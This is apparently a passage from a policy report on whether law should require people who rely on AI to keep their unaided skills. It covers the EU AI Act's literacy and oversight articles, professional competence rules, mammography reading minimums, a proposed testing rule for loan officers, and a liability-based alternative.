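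British regulators require banks and insurers to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the most disruption it can suffer before causing intolerable harm to customers or the financial system. Firms must be able to stay within that limit. Like the legal team, they have to decide how long a task can wait, but a regulator checks their answer. The limit applies whatever caused the disruption, so a bank cannot excuse a long interruption by blaming its AI supplier.

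US bank regulators rely on non-binding guidance. In 2023 the Federal Reserve and two other agencies advised banks to plan to move the work to another supplier, bring it in-house or discontinue it if a supplier relationship ends. These options match three rungs of the ladder.

A firm can bring the work in-house only if someone on its staff can do it. A bank could meet DORA's exit requirement by arranging a second AI provider and testing the switch every year, even if none of its analysts could assess a loan without an AI model.

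## Rules that require people to stay competent

The rules on suppliers cover the loss of a tool. Other rules cover the people who do the work and impose three duties that are easy to confuse. Suppose a bank uses AI to assess loan applications.

- **A person must be present.** A loan officer signs every refusal.
- **The person must be competent.** The officer has the right training or qualification.
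- **The person must stay competent.** The officer shows from time to time that she can still assess an application herself.

To confirm that a worker is still competent, an inspector needs recent test results or a record of applications the worker has assessed without AI. Signatures and certificates show only that the worker was present and was once competent.

A signature alone may not show that anyone checked the decision carefully. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna had rejected more than 300,000 payment requests in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software had selected the requests, and the doctors signed the rejections in batches. Cigna disputed the account. In IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, Johannes Walter of the German research institute ZEW complains that too many people see human oversight "as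 a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, places duties on providers, which supply AI systems, and on deployers, which use them at work. The strictest duties apply to high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, score borrowers or form part of a medical device. Three articles deal with the competence of the people involved. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, changed the wording of one and the dates of the other two.

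| Article | Main duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support their staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025, with weaker wording since 27 July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them | 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit; 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers assign competent people to oversee high-risk systems | The same dates as Article 14 |

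Article 4 has the widest reach because it covers AI systems of every risk level. It would apply to the contract-review team from the earlier examples, whose tool would probably not count as high-risk. The article originally required organisations to do their best to ensure "a sufficient level of AI literacy" among staff. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the law, shows that organisations now only have to take measures to support the development of AI literacy, and need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual".

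The preamble to the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that the earlier, stricter AI literacy duty did not suit every organisation and especially burdened smaller ones. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) calls the new version an "obligation of means", so organisations must still make an effort to promote literacy but do not have to achieve a result.

Even the stricter version would not have preserved anyone's professional skills. The act defines AI literacy as the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and to understand its opportunities, risks and possible harms. A doctor could know every weakness of the software that highlights growths during a colonoscopy and still be out of practice at finding growths herself.

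The European Commission's *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, override them and stop them. Those people must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency" to rely on a system too much, which psychologists call automation bias.

Awareness of automation bias is unlikely to be enough. Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review that found that people with an imperfect decision aid miss problems it fails to flag and follow its wrong advice. Experts did this too, and neither training nor instructions prevented it. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal effects of naming this bias in the act. They note that the act leaves important decisions to the developers and users of AI, and they call for more research on how people work with it.

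Article 14 also lets an overseer decide not to use the system in a particular case. This helps only if somebody can do the work another way, which the article does not require. Its closest rule to independent checking covers systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anybody acts on it, but nobody has to test how well those two people recognise faces. EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this rule.

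The clearest duty about people is in Article 26, which requires deployers to assign oversight to individuals with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and to give them the support they need. Deployers must also suspend a system if they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a serious risk. A bank that suspended its loan software would need officers who could assess loans by hand, but the article doesn't require it to have any. It also leaves deployers free to organise their own staff and resources. Gan and Gan observe that the act does not specify how overseers should stay competent once AI does the routine work, or how anyone would verify their competence for periods when the AI is unavailable.

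Neither article applies yet. Under the original timetable, the duties for uses such as hiring and credit would have started in August 2026 and those for regulated products in August 2027. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* gives the new dates as December 2027 and August 2028. The Omnibus also lets the Commission limit some requirements, including Article 14, for AI in certain products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. The Commission cannot limit Article 26 in this way, so a hospital would keep its duty to assign competent overseers.

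Guidance from the Commission could fill the gap. Its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk. According to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission draft guidelines high-risk AI systems*, they say that involving a person does not remove a system from that category. Advice on unaided practice would belong in two further sets that the Commission planned for 2026, one on the high-risk requirements and one on the duties of providers and deployers, both listed in European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*.

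The Commission's *AI Literacy Questions and Answers*, written before the Omnibus, warns that asking staff to read a system's instructions may be "ineffective and insufficient". This is sound advice, but the document does not set a test of staff competence.

Countries and professions could go further than the act requires. Article 26 leaves other duties under EU and national law in place, so a medical regulator could require doctors to read a certain number of scans without AI.

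### Professional and financial rules

Professional rules on competence are older than generative AI, and several include the duty that the AI Act lacks. For each case, the table shows the duty and the routine check on people who have already qualified.

| People covered | Wording of the duty | Routine check after qualification |
|---|---|---|
| American lawyers, under the American Bar Association's model rules | "legal knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation" | Training hours in most states |
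| Solicitors in England and Wales | "maintain your competence to carry out your role" | A yearly declaration |
| British doctors | "be competent in all aspects of your work" | Yearly appraisal, and renewal of the licence every five years |
| Accountants and auditors, under the international ethics code | "attain and maintain professional knowledge and skill" | Training requirements, and inspection of selected audits |
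| British financial advisers | Employers must ensure that they "remain competent for their role" | Regular review by the employer |

All these professions test people without AI in closed examinations at the start of their careers. None of the routine checks in the table repeats such a test. An inspector who reads an audit file sees the finished work but cannot tell from it what the auditor would have found without software. A solicitor can declare in good faith that she has kept up her skills, because nothing has shown her otherwise.

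Other checks are stricter but still don't measure unaided skill. Some American specialty boards test doctors' knowledge throughout their careers, but certification is legally voluntary and several boards let doctors look things up while they answer. An American securities broker who has been out of the industry for more than two years generally has to pass the entry exam again. That rule resembles the limits on pilots who haven't landed an aircraft recently, but it depends on whether the broker was registered with a firm, so a broker who stayed registered wouldn't have to retake the exam even if software had done all her analysis.

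Professional bodies have responded to AI mainly by telling members to understand it. In 2024 the American Bar Association advised lawyers to learn the capabilities and limits of the generative AI tools they use. An international auditing standard already listed automation bias among the errors that can distort an auditor's judgement. The Law Society of England and Wales goes further, saying solicitors must remain able to work without AI, but it does not test whether they can.

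### US state laws that reserve decisions to people

Some American states forbid companies to leave certain decisions to software. California's rule for health insurers, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying care as medically unnecessary. Only a doctor or other licensed professional may make that decision, and that person must be "competent to evaluate the specific clinical issues involved". Arizona requires an insurer's medical director to review such denials individually and use independent medical judgement. Illinois has barred AI from making independent therapeutic decisions since August 2025, and a licensed professional must approve any treatment plan AI writes.

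California's wording requires the reviewer to be competent as well as present, so it is stronger than a rule that requires only a signature. But the usual evidence of competence is a licence, which shows that the reviewer met the standard when she received it. None of the three laws requires her to assess a sample of cases before seeing the software's recommendation, which would be the simplest test of whether her judgement is independent. An insurer could therefore comply while its reviewers gradually stopped forming their own views.

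### The practice floor in breast screening

Breast screening has something close to aviation's rules. Under US federal regulations, a doctor who interprets breast X-rays, or mammograms, must have read at least 960 examinations over 24 months. A doctor who falls short has to requalify by reading 240 examinations under direct supervision, or enough to bring the total back to 960 if that is fewer. Britain's national screening programme expects its readers to interpret at least 5,000 mammograms a year. They also read standard sets of test images for which the organisers know the correct answers.

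Both the American rule and the British programme set a minimum number of mammograms to read. The American rule also requires a supervised return to practice, and the British programme tests readers regularly. Reading a mammogram is a matter of judgement, so a regulator could not dismiss minimum practice requirements as working only for physical skills.

But the American rule does not distinguish between examinations read with and without AI, so a doctor could reach 960 by approving the software's findings. The number of examinations is also a weak guide to skill when cancers are rare. Screening finds about five cancers in every thousand women, so 960 examinations would include only about five, and a doctor who missed one might not hear about it for a year or more. Test images solve this problem because the organisers can include as many cancers as they need.

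### What a full rule would contain

A rule for AI-dependent work could borrow from all of these. For the bank's loan officers, it would need four parts.

1. **A named task.** Officers must be able to spot an application whose income figures do not support the loan. A general duty to understand lending would be too vague to test.
2. **A minimum volume.** Each officer assesses ten applications a month before seeing the AI's answer, and the bank runs the AI afterwards as a check.
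3. **A periodic test.** Once a year she assesses 40 unfamiliar applications without AI, half of them faulty. Her score has to count sound applications she wrongly rejects as well as faulty ones she misses.
4. **A supervised return.** An officer who falls short works beside a colleague whose skills are current, for a fixed number of cases, and then takes a new test.

Naming the task matters because a headcount can hide a shortage of the people who are hardest to replace. Gan and Gan give the example of a machine-learning conference whose submissions rose by 59.8 percent in a year. The organisers more than doubled the number of reviewers, which would have counted as an improvement under a rule that measured only how many people were checking papers. But the number of senior people who weigh the reviews and help make decisions grew by only 31.9 percent, so each of them had about a fifth more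 papers.

A regulator should also let staff practise on substitutes for ordinary work. Gan and Gan cite research in medical education in which structured practice on simulators taught some skills better than traditional clinical training. Officers might learn more from ten well-chosen old applications than from whichever ten arrive that month. The yearly test would show whether the substitute works, which is a reason to make the test compulsory and give employers some freedom over how staff practise.

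### The case for making it law

Firms do not bear all the harm when their workers' unaided skills fail, and in Gan and Gan's simulation this led them to maintain too little unaided skill. A hospital saves money every day by skipping practice, for example, while patients suffer most of the harm from a missed cancer. Harm that falls on others is the usual argument for safety regulation, and the argument is strongest where the injured person did not choose the provider.

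Competition makes the problem worse because, as in Singh and colleagues' model, a firm can save money by hiring people its rivals have trained. A rule that applies to every firm removes that advantage. If an unaided loan assessment takes an hour, the rule above would require 120 hours of practice and 40 hours of testing from each officer every year, about 8 percent of her time. Few banks would give up that much time if their competitors didn't have to.

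Customers cannot easily correct for this by choosing better firms, because AI makes everybody's work look good. Bauer cites a 2025 study by Galdin and Silbert of an online labour market where written applications almost stopped predicting who would complete the job once language models could write them. In the study's simulation of a market without that signal, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

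### The case against

Cost is the most obvious objection, and the 8 percent above is probably too low for slower work. The example also leaves out the time spent writing and marking the tests. A small firm may have nobody to supervise a colleague's return, so a rule meant to preserve skill could push work towards large firms.

The test might also be too unreliable to decide who may work. If the officer has to find 16 of the 20 faulty applications, someone who normally catches 90 percent of faults would fail about 4 percent of the time, and someone who catches only 70 percent would pass about 24 percent of the time. With 50 faulty applications and a pass mark of 40, those figures fall to about 1 and 8 percent, but adding 50 sound applications would make the test 100 hours long. Mammograms suit this kind of test because a reader needs only a minute or so for each. For contracts, examiners would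 have to use short extracts, which test less of the job.

A more important objection in the long run is that people may add little when the AI does the work better. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, reviewed 140 studies and found positive results for teams of people and AI in 121, including 75 of the 88 on diagnosis. They warn against treating this as an average effect, because the studies measured different things, often in controlled settings, and seldom followed patients. They also cite an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which AI could improve clinicians' performance, but teams rarely did better than both the clinician alone and the AI alone. Nearly all this evidence is short-term, so it does not show what happens to clinicians' own skill. But it makes it hard to justify asking a doctor to treat a patient without a tool that would probably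 help.

Checking each practice case with the AI before acting on it removes most of that harm. This doesn't work when the patient can't wait, or when the doctor performs the examination only once, as in a colonoscopy, because a second examination to find what she missed would be unpleasant and carry some risk. For such work, doctors should practice on recordings or simulators, even if they are less realistic.

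A legal minimum could also outlast its usefulness. If regulators had once required every keyhole surgeon to practise open abdominal surgery, the rule might have stayed in force long after most of them stopped needing the skill. Such a rule should expire unless the regulator renews it based on the test results it has collected.

The objections are weaker against a narrow rule. A regulator could start with tasks where a mistake injures somebody outside the firm, the work cannot wait and nobody else could take it over. It could require the test first and publish results by organisation, then add a minimum volume only where scores were falling. It could also set the standard as a share of errors people must catch during an outage and let employers choose how to meet it. Unlike a quota of practice hours, this would give employers credit for methods other than practice. In Gan and Gan's simulation,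 tolerating false alarms on 20 percent of sound cases instead of 5 percent would have let the organisation with the strongest checker catch 50.6 percent of errors when the checker failed, up from 21.5 percent, without extra training.

### Bauer's alternative: accepting liability

Bauer proposes that a firm could promise to pay for its mistakes as a way to show clients that it has kept its unaided skill. The promise works as a signal because it costs a skilled firm less than an unskilled one.

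Suppose two law firms each review 1,000 contracts a year with the same AI, which makes a serious mistake in ten of them. Lawyers at the first firm catch nine of the ten mistakes, and lawyers at the second catch five. Each missed mistake costs the client €100,000. If both firms promised to cover these losses, the first would pay €100,000 a year and the second €500,000. If clients would pay €300,000 more a year for that promise, the first firm would gain €200,000 by making it and the second would lose €200,000. Only the first firm would then make the promise, so clients could tell which firm was more skilled without testing its lawyers.

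The promise is less informative when clients cannot always prove that the firm was at fault. If they succeed only half the time, expected payments fall to €50,000 and €250,000, and the less skilled firm can profit from making the same promise. For the promise to distinguish the two firms again, the payment for each proven mistake has to rise to €200,000, twice the client's actual loss. In general, the agreed payment must be at least the loss divided by the probability of proving fault.

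Contract law limits this in four ways.

- **Courts may refuse to enforce a large payment.** English and American courts strike down agreed damages that are out of proportion to the client's legitimate interest. Bauer assumes that American courts would enforce no more than the loss itself, and that English courts would enforce about three times the loss. He bases the English figure partly on a case in which judges accepted a default interest rate four times the normal one.
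- **Small promises may not be worth suing over.** If a claim would cost more to bring than it would recover, the promise means nothing, and less skilled firms make no promise at all.
- **The law may forbid firms to exclude liability.** In Germany, a firm that uses standard terms has to accept some liability whatever its skill. A skilled firm must then promise more to stand out, which brings it closer to the maximum a court will enforce.
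- **Somebody else may pay.** In German child protection the state takes over the liability, so a promise from the provider carries no information. Payment through a shared indemnity scheme, as in Britain's National Health Service, weakens the signal in a similar way.

A firm also cannot credibly promise more than it could pay. Bauer compared five occupations across several legal systems. Of the ten combinations of occupation and market in Britain and the United States, only British software development and British audit met his full condition. In British legal research, a client could expect to recover about €10,000 of a €12,500 loss because the firm's ability to pay was limited.

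Where courts will not enforce a larger payment, Bauer suggests that firms make their mistakes easier to prove. They could keep detailed logs, agree in advance what counts as acceptable work and preserve the records needed to reconstruct a decision. This would help clients even if the signal failed, because clients who can prove fault are more likely to be compensated.

The evidence for the proposal is theoretical. Bauer writes that his figures illustrate how legal systems differ and do not estimate any law's effects. He also declares a commercial interest. He founded and runs the firm Aegis Compliance and Strategies, and he wrote and published a German book for practitioners that draws on the same research. Companies that adopted his approach would probably need the kind of advice his firm sells, though that is no reason to reject the mathematics.

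The promise also doesn't guarantee that a firm's lawyers have kept the skill a manual backup needs. A firm might be able to afford the promise because it has a better AI. Its mistakes would then stay rare, and clients would not discover its lawyers' lack of skill until the AI service failed. Bauer himself says that liability can make skill visible to clients, but that producing skill takes investment and practice.

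Liability and testing could still work together. An insurer that covered these promises would lose money on firms whose staff could not cope without AI, so it would have a reason to ask for the results of tests taken without AI before setting a premium. A firm that kept its staff in practice would pay less, even if no law required that practice.
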